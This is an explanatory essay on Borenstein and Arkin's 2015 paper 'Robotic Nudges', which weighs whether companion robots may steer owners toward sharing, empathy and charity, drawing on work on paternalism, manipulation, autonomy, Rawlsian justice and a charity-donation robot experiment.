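# Borenstein and Arkin's "Robotic Nudges": Should Robots Make Their Users More Just?

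## What the paper asks and the terms it uses

*Robotic Nudges: The Ethics of Engineering a More Socially Just Human Being* (2015), by Jason Borenstein and Ron Arkin, asks whether designers may build companion robots that steer their owners toward more ethical behaviour. The improvement they have in mind is greater concern for other people. A companion robot is one meant for long-term personal interaction, as a friend, helper or caregiver. The term "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and means a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do while leaving every option open.

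Borenstein and Arkin both worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Borenstein as director of graduate research ethics programmes and Arkin as Regents' Professor in the School of Interactive Computing. The journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* received their manuscript on 27 October 2014, accepted it on 17 February 2015 and published it online that year. Citations to Borenstein and Arkin (2016) refer to the same paper, printed in volume 22(1), pages 31 to 46.

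Borenstein and Arkin argue that marketers, film-makers and websites already shape behaviour in ways people often fail to notice, and that companion robots will have more opportunities to do so than most devices. There is at least a presumptive case for nudging people for their own good, since people forget things and act against their own interests. Borenstein and Arkin grant that case for the sake of argument and turn to a harder one, in which the robot nudges its owner mainly for somebody else's benefit. To illustrate what "more ethical" could mean, they use the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice. For example, a robot might encourage a child to share toys or an adult to give to charity. They then compare three designs, in which nudging stays off until the owner chooses it, stays on until the owner switches it off, or cannot be switched off. Finally, they ask whether a designer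 should put the robot's owner or society first, and they find existing professional codes too general to settle the question. Their stated purpose is to "highlight ethical complexities in this realm rather than provide definitive answers", so the paper is valuable mostly for the distinctions it draws.

Arkin came to the question after years of building such machines. In an interview with Mike Brown, *"Robotic Nudging" Might Make Us Happier and Less Embarrassed*, he describes a decade of work with Sony on the Aibo robot dog and the Qrio humanoid. The robots were meant to be companions, displaying emotion and responding to their owner's so that a strong bond could form. A later project put a small humanoid between patients with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The robot would estimate shame or embarrassment from what it observed, physiological signals or the conversation,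 and use subtle cues to draw more empathy from the caregiver or ease the patient's shame. *Robotic Nudges* asks about the same arrangement as when this robot nudges the caregiver to help the patient, with one person nudged for another's benefit.

Arkin had earlier written about military robots that comply with the laws of war. Borenstein and Arkin cite that work as a precedent for encoding standards of conduct in a machine. They add that the designer of a companion robot would be encoding morality, which is not written down in treaties as the laws of war are.

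### What counts as a nudge

Borenstein and Arkin introduce the nudge loosely, as an attempt to shape behaviour without legal or regulatory means. Thaler and Sunstein's definition, which the philosopher Gerald Dworkin quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, is stricter. It uses the term "choice architecture" for the way a situation presents people with their options. A nudge is a feature of that architecture that changes behaviour predictably, forbids no option, leaves economic incentives largely as they were and is easy to avoid. In the interview *How does 'nudging' work as an intervention technique?* (Fusaro, Sunstein and colleagues, 2021), Sunstein says that taxes, subsidies, mandates and bans are not nudges, but that a sign warning of a strong current is one, because people can still swim.

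Borenstein and Arkin take two illustrations from Thaler and Sunstein. Cash machines now routinely return the customer's card before they release the money. People who came for cash tend to walk off once they have it, so a machine that paid out first would collect a good many forgotten cards. With the order reversed, the customer takes the card almost without thinking. (Strictly speaking, the machine does close one path, since nobody can take the money and leave the card in the slot. Nobody wants that path, which is probably why the example seems so innocuous.)

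The other example, the slogan "Don't Mess with Texas", appeals to Texans' pride in their state. Borenstein and Arkin call it a state motto, but it began as the slogan of an anti-litter campaign. Thaler and Sunstein rate it among the state's most effective measures of its kind. The slogan itself carries no fine, and drivers can still throw a can out of the window. It benefits everyone who uses the road, including the driver. So one of the paper's two stock examples is already a nudge for other people's good, though Borenstein and Arkin don't mention this. Such nudges have since become more common. In the interview with Fusaro and colleagues, for example, Sunstein mentions that households in Switzerland are automatically enrolled in clean-energy programmes unless they opt out.

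Thaler and Sunstein explain why small changes can affect behavior by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. The Automatic System produces quick, instinctive reactions, and the Reflective System handles deliberate reasoning. The Automatic System runs most of daily life, because pouring a glass of water or climbing a staircase would be exhausting if each movement took full attention. Many nudges, like the cash machine, work by biasing the Automatic System. Others, such as calorie counts on a menu, simply give the Reflective System information.

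Borenstein and Arkin note that one can see the value of nudges without accepting this theory of the mind. A version of the theory also shaped Arkin's engineering. In 1986 the psychologists Norman and Shallice distinguished automatic from willed control of action, and Arkin modelled robot software on this distinction, combining fast reactions with slower deliberation. Borenstein and Arkin call this hybrid the de facto standard in robotics.

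### Paternalism

Paternalism is interference with someone's choices for that person's own good. Dworkin sets three conditions for it: the act interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, it happens without the person's consent, and it is done only because the actor believes it will do the person good. Autonomy here means a person's meaningful ability to make choices about their own life. Borenstein and Arkin discuss the word in a footnote because roboticists use it for a machine that makes decisions without a human in the loop.

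Borenstein and Arkin divide paternalism into weak and strong. Weak paternalism means intervening when a person presumably lacks information or competence and would have chosen differently with it. Strong paternalism means overriding a voluntary choice. Their example of the strong kind is the law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, which applies even to riders who understand the risk and would rather go without. They write that strong paternalism needs a stronger justification because it intrudes further on autonomy.

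Borenstein and Arkin treat "weak" and "soft" paternalism as synonyms, and likewise "strong" and "hard". They cite an earlier version of Dworkin's encyclopedia entry, which now distinguishes the two pairs. Their weak and strong paternalism roughly match Dworkin's soft and hard paternalism. Dworkin uses "weak" for interfering with people's means and "strong" for interfering with their ends. Forcing a seat belt on a driver who prefers safety to convenience is weak paternalism, because it corrects a poor choice of means. Forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in their hair to safety is strong paternalism, because it overrides an end.

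A robot that reminds an owner to give to charity, when the owner intends to give but keeps forgetting, helps with the means to an end the owner already has. A robot designed to make an indifferent owner care about poverty is meant to change the owner's ends, and that owner may already have all the relevant information. Engineering "a more socially just human being" sounds like changing ends, though several of Borenstein and Arkin's examples would suit a forgetful owner as well as an indifferent one.

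Thaler and Sunstein call their view libertarian paternalism. It holds that institutions may steer people toward choices that improve their lives, so long as people remain free to choose any option. They count this as a weak paternalism because choices "are not blocked, fenced off, or significantly burdened". Dworkin doubts that it is paternalism at all. A warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with smokers' liberty, and one could replace the word "paternalism" with "benevolence" without losing anything important. Dworkin also points out that some nudges are meant to help someone other than the chooser, as when pictures of starving infants move people to give to Oxfam.

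Borenstein and Arkin are most interested in robots that are in the same position, and they say that such designs go beyond paternalism. Moral paternalism, which is interference to protect or improve a person's character, is a closer fit, and they list it among the worries about robotic nudges.

### Persuasive technology

The study of machines that change their users is older than the literature on nudging. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defines persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think about something. Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, defines its subject as "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors".

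Intent is essential to this definition. A rainstorm may lead people to buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them, because it has no intent. On Fogg's account, machines have no intentions either, so a computer's persuasive purpose comes from the people who make it, give it to others or adopt it. A companion robot's purpose might come from all three: a manufacturer that wants to promote kindness, a daughter who gives the robot to her father to keep him active, and a father who accepts it because he would like to be more generous.

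A robot that looks disappointed when a child refuses to share is persuasive technology, and it is also a nudge if the child can easily ignore it. Many nudges involve no computer, such as placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. A cafeteria manager who shelves food at random still influences what people eat, but persuasion in Fogg's sense must be intentional. Some persuasive technology is not a nudge. Fogg's list of ethically questionable systems includes one that monitors whether restaurant staff wash their hands and a software installer that seems to require registration to finish. The monitoring presumably works through fear of the employer, which is an incentive, and the installer makes the option of skipping registration look unavailable.

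Fogg also observed that people respond to a computer as a social actor when it has a voice, a face, or a role such as coach or pet, and that it can then offer social support or sanction. Borenstein and Arkin rely on this mechanism, though they do not cite Fogg.

### What is different about a robot

Borenstein and Arkin concede that no sharp line separates robots from other electronic devices. They collect some partial tests: a robot is programmable, mechanically capable and flexible; it senses, thinks and acts; and it directs at least some of its own behaviour. They put most weight on two features from Arkin's 1998 book on behaviour-based robotics. Embodiment means the robot has a physical body, and no simulation can faithfully reproduce how that body interacts with the world. Situatedness means the robot operates on the real world around it, not on an abstract representation of it. They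 exclude prosthetic limbs because they connect directly to the human body, and chatbots because they exist only in a virtual realm. They also set aside robots in public places, such as a greeter at a train station, to concentrate on private life.

Borenstein and Arkin's decision to leave out chatbots makes sense, given how much they expect a robot's body to influence people. A robot can move closer or keep its distance, cross its arms, tilt its head, or pat someone on the back. A phone can remind its owner of a meeting, but it cannot offer a hug or play catch. They expect a physical robot to have a stronger presence than an avatar or an app, and therefore to influence behaviour more lastingly. They also expect a genuine companion robot to take part in more of its owner's life than other devices do. This second claim is weaker, because phones already go nearly everywhere their owners go, but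 can't as easily match a robot's touch and posture.

A designer can also control a robot more precisely and predictably than one person can control another. If the designer allows it, the user can choose which behaviours the robot may perform, which nobody can do with a human companion. Borenstein and Arkin suggest that this choice might even increase the user's liberty.

Neither point separates a robot from an ordinary app, which also follows its designer's code and has a settings menu. A robot would be new in combining the adjustability of software with something like a friend's range of gesture and touch. But the designer can't specify the effect of the robot's movements and words on a particular owner as precisely as the movements and words themselves, and the user has no power of selection if the robot's nudges can't be turned off.

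Borenstein and Arkin warn against designing a robot to copy whatever friends and relatives do, even if the robot is likened to a friend. Among people, whether an act is acceptable depends on who does it. A parent may offer a child a reward for behaving better, but most people would object if a stranger did the same. A robot would therefore have to tell people apart and judge whether it knows them well enough. Even then, a tap on the arm to get someone's attention, which is often acceptable between people, might seem intrusive or threatening from a robot, and the robot might hurt someone by accident.

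Borenstein and Arkin draw a distinction, which they admit is perhaps crude, between positive nudges, which use rewards or words of encouragement, and negative nudges, which use words or mannerisms that indicate disappointment. Some of this fits poorly with the strict definition of a nudge, because a reward of any size changes economic incentives, although a word of praise does not. The payments some companies use to get employees to exercise, which Borenstein and Arkin also discuss as nudging, change these incentives too.

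Borenstein and Arkin's example of a negative nudge is a robot that detects smoke and repeatedly says "please do not smoke cigarettes in here". This might well deter the smoker, but they argue that an effective design isn't necessarily appropriate, since it may constrain the user's autonomy and the user could find it overly intrusive. It may also stop working if the owner gets angry and starts to avoid the robot. Repetition also fits poorly with the idea that a nudge is easy to avoid. A smoker can ignore one polite request, but if the robot starts again with every cigarette, the smoker can't smoke at home without being nagged.

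## Whether a robot may nudge its owner for other people's benefit

Borenstein and Arkin start from the premises that it is sometimes acceptable to nudge people for their own good, as when an employer automatically enrols staff in a pension scheme, and that robots can nudge. For the second premise, they cite evidence that people comply more readily with a robot that shows emotion while making a request, and a report that owning a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, makes people want to be cleaner. They then ask whether a robot may also nudge its owner for somebody else's good.

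The two premises don't settle whether a robot may nudge its owner for other people's benefit. The pension case is persuasive because the employee who gets the nudge also gets the pension. Borenstein and Arkin add that if the world would be better with more people acting for social justice, the next step is to work out how to bring that about. But a better world doesn't justify every means of reaching it, and a designer can't determine from this premise what a robot may do to a particular owner.

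### The parent and the lonely child

In Borenstein and Arkin's test case, a parent is trying to finish some work while a child has been sitting alone in front of the television for a long time. The robot taps the parent to draw attention to the child. The tap is meant to spare the child some loneliness, but it might startle the parent, who might also take it as an accusation of bad parenting.

A designer could defend the tap as good for the parent, who may later regret the missed evenings or may need a break. The designer could also argue that the tap might improve the parent's character by making the parent more attentive, or could cite only the benefit to the child. Borenstein and Arkin have the child's benefit in mind, and they say that the robot's action is therefore not paternalism, since it interferes with one person for the good of another.

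One tap can serve all of these purposes at once. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, notes that policies often have several justifications and suggests that a policy is paternalistic only if policymakers would have carried it out even without a non-paternalistic reason. Whether a robot's tap is paternalistic depends largely on what triggers it. The tap is for the parent's benefit if the robot counts the parent's hours at the desk and would tap just as readily when the child is at a friend's house. If the robot instead counts the hours the child spends alone, and would not tap a workaholic who has no children, the tap is for the child's benefit.

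Libertarian paternalism defends only nudges that make people better off by their own judgement. If a robot taps a parent for the child's sake, the parent is still free to choose, as long as the tap is easy to ignore, but may well not be better off. The parent could miss a deadline and reasonably conclude that the evening went worse. A designer who wants to help the child therefore needs a different defence of the nudge.

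Borenstein and Arkin consider nudging owners for other people's benefit ethically murkier than paternalism, but this is only partly right. Liberals have often found it easier to justify interfering with people to protect others than for their own good. As Hausman reads *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill objected to using social power over individuals except to protect other people. A robot that stops its owner from hitting a child raises fewer doubts than one that stops its owner from smoking. But Mill hardly had harms like a lonely evening in mind, and in many of Borenstein and Arkin's examples, such as encouraging charitable giving, the robot prompts its owner to help others rather than preventing the owner from harming them.

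### Duties the law does not enforce

Moles (2015), in *Nudging for Liberals*, offers a defence that fits these cases better. Moles follows Rawls, as Borenstein and Arkin do in their illustrations, and holds that the state may not rely on contested views about what makes a life worthwhile, but may nudge people to fulfil duties that it would be wrong to enforce. According to Moles, people have no right to keep all of their after-tax income in a world with so much poverty. They do have a right that nobody take the money and donate it for them, but a nudge doesn't violate that right. So an agency may show pictures of destitute children, suggest a larger donation than people would have thought of, or invite donors to commit to giving a little more each year.

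A parent's duty to keep a child company fits this description well. The law punishes neglect, but nobody may force a parent to leave a desk because a child is lonely. If the parent does owe the child some time that evening, and can easily ignore the robot's tap, Moles's argument would seem to permit the tap.

Moles also considers paternalistic nudges more controversial than nudges for other people's benefit, the reverse of Borenstein and Arkin's view. Moles accepts paternalistic nudges only where they help people act on commitments they already have.

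Moles is writing about governments, and the argument doesn't apply straightforwardly to a robot, which would have to know whether its owner has a duty at that moment. A parent who must finish a report by midnight to pay the rent may owe their child a long breakfast, but not an hour while the report is unfinished. A general duty to fight poverty doesn't specify which charity to support or when. Many good deeds aren't duties, and the argument doesn't justify a robot in nudging its owner toward those.

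Moles would also go further than a nudge. In one example, Joe won't jump into a shallow pond to save a drowning child because he fears the water is too cold, and Moles thinks it's permissible to tell him falsely that it's warm. This is plausible because a life is at stake and Joe's discomfort is trivial, but it doesn't follow that a robot may deceive a parent about a child who is merely lonely.

### Manipulation and respect

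Borenstein and Arkin raise the philosophical objection that manipulating rational agents is usually wrong, and that good motives may not excuse it. They don't develop the point much, but Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch had already done so in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom, which depends on the alternatives open to a person, from autonomy, which depends on the person's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. Rational persuasion uses facts and valid arguments, whereas many nudges exploit psychological weaknesses such as inertia or inattention, and so reduce autonomy even though every alternative remains open.

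To show how serious this can be, Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes the subliminal message "Brush your teeth!" during television programmes. They think that if it worked, it might threaten liberty more than a seat-belt law does, because a driver who buckles up under threat of a fine has at least chosen to. They admit that people who try to persuade by reason may be fooling themselves, since a soft smile may persuade more than the argument it accompanies. But they argue that even if purely rational persuasion were impossible, trying to convince people would still have a very different aim from exploiting their inattention.

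A robot could report that the child has been watching television alone for three hours, which gives the parent a fact to weigh. Or it could hang its head and stare at the floor until the parent feels guilty enough to get up. Hausman and Welch make an exception for unavoidable influence, such as where a cafeteria puts its food. That exception doesn't cover the robot's tap, because the robot doesn't have to tap the parent at all. They are also more accepting of nudges that counteract a foible without favouring one choice, such as cooling-off periods. A neutral reminder of the time might qualify, but a tap meant to get the parent up from the desk favours one choice.

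In *The Ethics of Nudging*, Sunstein answers such worries by arguing that respect for autonomy can support nudging, partly because some nudges let people devote their limited attention to what matters most to them. A parent who cares more about the child than about the job could see the tap this way.

Moles answers the charge of manipulation by adopting a narrower definition from the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which manipulating people means moving their beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideal. Making people feel guilty about something that doesn't merit guilt is therefore manipulative, but showing pictures of starving children to people who would otherwise feel too little is not. Moles also describes "cognitive opportunism", which means exploiting a weakness one didn't cause, as a salesman does with an exhausted customer. Moles argues that even manipulation and opportunism can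 be permissible when the target can resist almost effortlessly and the goal is legitimate.

By this standard, the robot's hanging head is acceptable if it makes the parent feel what the situation warrants, and manipulative if it makes the parent feel worse. But the designer has to choose the display long before anyone knows how much guilt a particular parent should feel on a particular night. And if the parent gets up because the robot seems hurt, the robot has manipulated the parent through a false belief, since it feels nothing, no matter how much the parent owed the child.

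Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, argues that something is lost even when a nudge is gentle, open and in line with what the person wants. Enoch separates two values: sovereignty, which is having the final say, and non-alienation, which is living by one's deep commitments. Suppose a customer keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon, and the cafeteria owner moves the bacon away from eye level. Both values are intact, since the customer can still take the bacon but ends up with a kosher lunch. But the customer's choice no longer explains the lunch, or not fully, because a good explanation has to mention where the bacon was. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke.

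Enoch concentrates on paternalistic nudges and suggests that other considerations may matter more elsewhere, but the account extends fairly easily to the parent. The parent may have stopped working partly out of a wish to be with the child and partly because the robot tapped the parent on the arm. The more the tap explains the choice, the less autonomous the choice is. Enoch thinks that merely giving someone information doesn't reduce autonomy in this way, so the spoken report is again preferable to the hanging head. But Enoch counts even a spoken message as partly a nudge if an employer deliberately delivers it in a deep voice because people trust deep voices. The same concern could apply to robots, since a designer has to choose every robot's voice.

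The kosher customer is a favourable case because the nudge serves a commitment the customer already has. Much the same is true of a parent who wants to be more attentive. But an owner who has thought about charity and decided against it has no such commitment, so a successful nudge would also damage that owner's non-alienation.

Enoch concludes that nudging is wrong, other things being equal, in relationships that include a duty not to influence each other in that way. Couples generally have a strong duty of this kind. It is less clear what a manufacturer owes its customers, but if a company sells its robot as a friend, people can reasonably hold the company to a friend's standards.

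Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, criticises Borenstein and Arkin's proposal. Lara argues that if a robot used incentives and disincentives to foster Rawlsian attitudes, its owner would accept the designer's aims blindly, and the freedom to refuse would be too slight to make up for this. Lara would instead build SocrAI, a conversational assistant that takes no side on substantive values. The user proposes an answer to a moral problem, and the assistant questions its facts, concepts and logic until the user defends or revises it. Lara named GPT-3 as a possible basis for SocrAI, and chatbots have since become far better at this kind of dialogue.

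SocrAI would treat the parent with more respect than a tap does, but it would do less for the child. A parent who reasons well may decide to keep working. Lara concedes that many users will find the questioning unpleasant and that only people who already value an examined life will be willing to take part. A parent who has lost track of time has no bad argument to correct and only needs a reminder.

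Rodogno, in *Who Is Afraid of Robotic Nudges?*, argues that liberalism gives no single answer about nudging by robots, because the answer depends on how one understands autonomy and values it politically. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, describes the main theories. Procedural theories consider only how people arrive at their actions. In Harry Frankfurt's version, people act autonomously when they act on desires that they want to have. Substantive theories also require the right values, which in some Kantian versions include the dignity of all rational agents. A robot that made a callous owner considerate might therefore increase the owner's autonomy on a Kantian theory, while on Frankfurt's theory it would first depend on whether the owner wants to have the new desires. Both kinds of theory typically require that a person's values not result from manipulation, which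 limits how designers may use nudges.

Rodogno also distinguishes nudges that influence choices from those that influence thoughts and feelings, and holds that social robots are capable of both. The idea of keeping every option open is less clear when applied to feelings, since a parent can ignore the robot and go on typing but can't so easily avoid feeling guilty.

### Changing the owner's character

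Borenstein and Arkin also consider the objection that robotic nudges are a form of moral paternalism, a term they take from a 1977 article by C. E. Harris. Some people will find it repugnant to tamper with the owner's identity, and a companion robot has many ways to do so. The objection applies most directly to a designer who wants to make the parent a better person. A designer who cares only about the child could reply that the parent's character need not change, as long as the child gets some company. But a robot that taps the parent every evening for a year may well change the parent's character, whether or not anyone intended it to.

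People raise similar worries about moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical technology to improve people morally. Borenstein and Arkin reply that a robot could be less invasive than some of these interventions because people can shut it off, which makes its influence more reversible. They add that they would not allow governments to coerce citizens into using companion robots, even if this would make people better.

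Shutting off the robot stops the nudging but doesn't undo a habit the robot has already helped to form. Borenstein and Arkin write about reinforcing a user's "good" habits, and they hope that loosening rigid cliques among children would have benefits that last into adult life. If it does, a person who learned at five to play with outsiders won't unlearn it when the robot is turned off, and the child probably doesn't control the switch anyway. Such a habit would be harder to reverse than the effects of a drug that wears off overnight. If the effects do disappear with the robot, the influence is reversible, but the owner has only behaved better while the robot was running and hasn't become more just.

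Permanence isn't necessarily bad, since good parents and teachers also have permanent effects on children. Borenstein and Arkin could better reply that a robot works gradually. Lara complains that bioenhancement makes people passive recipients. People in therapy or education can think about the changes as they happen and reject some of them, but a direct alteration of the nervous system doesn't give them this chance. Lara cites studies in which patients found it hard to adopt a new self-image after deep brain stimulation. A parent who gets a tap from the robot every evening has many chances to object before a habit forms. But this only helps if the parent notices the nudge, and Borenstein and Arkin suspect that subtle cues may influence people more than lectures do.

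### Who controls the nudge

Borenstein and Arkin raise the practical objection that people will abuse nudges. People can use them to covertly push others to vote for certain candidates, spend too much or become intensely angry at part of the population. Borenstein and Arkin also mention an experiment in which researchers affected Facebook users' emotions by covertly altering the news stories those users saw. They respond that nudging is arguably justifiable in some circumstances, and that it is widely accepted for children and people with diminished capacity. This response shows that some nudges are legitimate, but it doesn't prevent the abusive ones.

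Abuse may be harder to detect when the nudge is for someone else's benefit. An owner whose robot encourages exercise can eventually tell whether they feel fitter, but one whose robot encourages donations spends money to help people they may never meet. If the manufacturer quietly steered donations to a charity it had ties with, the owner might not notice.

Buying a neutral robot may not be possible either. Ham and Spahn (2015) argue in *Shall I Show You Some Other Shirts Too?* that designers always create social robots partly to influence people. The influence is also mostly one-way. If a parent tells a friend that a remark was unfair, the friend may regret it and hold back next time, but a robot will hold back only if someone has built it to respond to complaints.

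In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) is more hopeful about machines that steer people. He defends "choice engines", AI systems that would help people choose. The law might authorise or even require them. By adapting to each person, they could compensate for missing information and bias while leaving people free to decide. Sunstein wants them to address the costs that people impose on their future selves and on others. His earlier article, *Brave New World?* (2025), suggests that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of costs to others, though requiring them to do so would not be a nudge.

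Sunstein acknowledges that self-interested or badly informed people could use choice engines to exploit the biases the engines are meant to correct, and he calls for legal safeguards. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* suggests that the greatest danger of a choice engine is "that it works". Lara worries that a personalised assistant, which learns from its user's past behaviour, could nudge in ways too subtle and opaque for anyone to scrutinise.

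Sunstein's defence would cover a robot that discourages its owner from playing loud music at midnight, since the noise harms the neighbours. It covers fewer of the nudges Borenstein and Arkin have in mind. Someone who doesn't give to charity usually does no new harm to the people the money would have helped. To justify nudging that person to give, a designer would need an argument like Moles's, that the owner owes those people something.

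## How a robot would teach sharing and giving, and whether it works

A designer who wants to make a robot's owner more just first needs an account of justice. Borenstein and Arkin use John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as their example, though they say another ethical theory could be used instead. Rawls asks which principles free and equal people would choose for their society, and arrives at two. The first entitles everyone to as much basic liberty as all can have equally. The second permits inequalities of wealth and authority only if they bring benefits for everyone, "and in particular for the least advantaged members of society". High pay for surgeons would pass this test if it drew more people into surgery and the poorest patients got better care as a result. In the fuller version of the second principle, Rawls also requires fair equality of opportunity and favours whichever arrangement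 does most for the worst-off.

### Teaching children to share

Borenstein and Arkin's main example is a robot in a playroom. It smiles when a child shares a toy and looks disappointed when the child refuses. It also encourages the child to play with less familiar children. The aim is to strengthen "inequality aversion", a dislike of unequal shares, and to weaken "parochialism", the habit of favouring one's own group. Borenstein and Arkin cite research on early education suggesting that children develop more empathy when adults expect kindness but don't force it. They add that a robot, unlike a tired parent, won't show anger or frustration unless someone programs it to. But it would still show disappointment, which a small child may not find much easier to take than anger.

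The two terms come from Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in young children*, who asked 229 children aged three to eight to divide sweets between themselves and another child. Each game offered one equal and one unequal division:

| Game | Equal division (chooser, other child) | Unequal division (chooser, other child) |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Envy | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
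| Sharing | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

The sharing game is the only one in which the chooser has to give up a sweet to make the division equal. About 9% of three- and four-year-olds did so, compared with about 45% of seven- and eight-year-olds. Most of the older children preferred equal divisions, whether the unequal option favoured them or the other child.

According to National Geographic's *Children learn to share by age 7-8*, children were 15–20% more likely to choose fairly in the prosocial game if the other child came from their own playgroup or school. Their willingness to give up a sweet for an outsider fell with age.

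A child who gets the robot at four will probably share more at eight anyway, so anyone testing it needs a comparison group of children without robots. The results also suggest that encouraging children to play with unfamiliar children is the more useful half of the proposal, because growing up doesn't seem to solve the problem this addresses.

### Whether the lesson is Rawlsian

Rawls wrote his two principles for the "basic structure" of society, meaning major institutions such as the constitution, the legal system and the economy, and not for choices like whether a five-year-old should share a toy lorry. The philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged this limit in *Where the Action Is* (1997) and *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Suppose a talented manager could work just as hard for a modest salary but refuses. The second principle then seems to allow a high salary, since the poor are better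 off when the manager works hard. Cohen replies that the inequality is necessary only because the manager insists on it, and that someone who truly accepted the principle wouldn't insist. He concludes that a just society needs an egalitarian ethos in everyday life as well as just laws.

If Cohen is right, Borenstein and Arkin have a reason to care about robot owners' attitudes as well as institutions. The philosopher Andrew Williams replies that principles of justice have to be public rules, so that people can check whether others follow them, and that an ethos is too vague for that. Even on Cohen's view, a four-year-old who learns to share toys is far from certain to become an adult who turns down a pay rise.

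Rawls offers a better way to connect such a robot to his theory. In the last part of *A Theory of Justice*, he describes how children acquire a sense of justice, first through their parents' love, then through cooperation in groups, and finally by coming to care about the principles themselves. A robot that helps children play together fairly could contribute to the middle stage. But it would then be an aid to moral development in general, and the second principle would do little to determine when it should smile.

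Inequality aversion also differs from the second principle. Suppose two children can end up with (5, 5) sweets or (8, 6). The second principle favours (8, 6), because the worse-off child gets six sweets instead of five. A child who dislikes inequality enough will choose (5, 5). If each child values their own sweets at 1 each and subtracts *w* for every sweet of difference between the shares, the child who would get six compares 5 with 6 − 2*w*, and prefers (5, 5) if *w* is more than ½. The child who would get eight compares 5 with 8 − 2*w*, and prefers (5, 5) only if *w* is more than 1½. The envy game involves a similar conflict, since a child who insists on one sweet each deprives the other child of a sweet and gains nothing.

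The robot's smile is compatible with Rawls in the simplest cases, where the number of toys is fixed and an equal split also gives the worse-off child as much as possible. But one child may build much faster, and both may have more fun if that child uses most of the bricks to build a fort. A robot that frowns at unequal piles would then discourage an arrangement that leaves both children better off.

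Klincewicz (2019), in *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice*, objects that disliking inequality and cliques is not specifically Rawlsian, since many other ethical theories are compatible with both attitudes. Borenstein and Arkin could welcome this, because parents could then agree on the robot without first agreeing on a theory. But Borenstein and Arkin would then need some other reason for teaching these attitudes and not others.

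Klincewicz would rather train the capacities that moral attitudes depend on, such as the ability to take another person's perspective, and borrows exercises from the Stoics. A robot could ask an owner who is upset by the news how much of it they can control, or prompt them to review their day before bed, as Seneca advised. It could also ask them to imagine losing something they love. Epictetus starts with a ceramic cup and moves on to one's wife and child, but Klincewicz sensibly thinks the second step is too much for a robot to raise with a happily married father. The Stoic ideal is to extend one's concern to relatives, neighbours and eventually all of humanity, and Klincewicz suggests measuring moral progress by how far this concern reaches.

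The evidence for these exercises is indirect. Klincewicz points out that cognitive behavioural therapy, which has Stoic roots, works for conditions such as anxiety and depression. But reducing people's anxiety may not make them more generous, and someone who has learned to stay calm about their own losses might also become calmer about other people's. The approach also favours some moral theories over others, as Klincewicz partly concedes, because concern for all of humanity is itself a moral ideal. Klincewicz also notes that emotional mechanisms matter more in young children and reasoning more later, so a robot's smile may well suit a four-year-old better than a question drawn from Seneca.

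### Adults, empathy and charity

For adults, Borenstein and Arkin imagine a robot that checks its owner's calendar and suggests helping with a literacy campaign when the owner is free. It might also encourage the owner to answer an emailed emergency appeal that seems legitimate. They justify this with Rawls's remark that everyone's well-being depends on social cooperation, since literacy and donations help more people take a full part in their community. These suggestions are again only loosely connected to his principles. A robot that strictly followed those principles would encourage its owner to support fairer schools and taxes, and many owners would object to that far more than to a reminder about charity.

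In their follow-up paper, *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin largely replace Rawls with empathy, by which they mean seeing the world from someone else's perspective and sharing that person's emotional state. They argue that the world would presumably be much better if people had more empathy, and that it can make children more willing to serve their community and less likely to be violent. A robot could remind its owner of other people's suffering, or object and change its posture when its owner uses a slur. It could show "sad eyes" when its owner doesn't donate and look happy when they do. It could also wait for a "vulnerable moment" to ask, which comes close to what Moles calls cognitive opportunism.

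Borenstein and Arkin acknowledge that charity doesn't always come from empathy. People also give out of guilt or for a tax break, so a rise in donations doesn't show that the robot has made anyone more empathetic. Some owners may find it condescending when a machine without feelings acts as if it has them. A robot could also be too persuasive, leading its owner to give away money needed for bills or the children's education.

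A deeper objection is that empathy may be a poor guide to helping people. Borenstein and Arkin cite the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who argues that empathy is subject to bias and leads to preferential treatment, and the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argues along similar lines. People feel more for those they easily identify with, and may neglect others who need more help. Borenstein and Arkin leave this dispute open, but it affects their own design. They suggest that a robot could recommend a heart charity to an owner with a family history of heart disease. This might well raise more money, but it relies on the owner's preference for a cause close to them, which is the kind of preference the robot in the playroom was supposed to weaken.

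### Experiments with robots

The experiments on robots and giving are much more modest than these proposals. In *Socially Contingent Humanoid Robot Head Behaviour Results in Increased Charity Donations*, Wills, Baxter and colleagues put a robot head with a projected face near the entrance of a university event to collect for an autism charity for 13 hours over two days. Every 15 minutes, the robot switched between a responsive condition, in which it turned to look at people, blinked and returned their smiles, and one in which only its lips moved. The script was the same in both, and the robot collected 32.2% more in the responsive condition.

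However, the total was only £61.41, which works out at roughly £35 for the responsive robot and £26 for the other. A single generous visitor could account for the difference, because Wills and colleagues didn't record how many people donated or how much each gave. Some visitors also found the robot "creepy" or "scary", especially when it tried to make eye contact.

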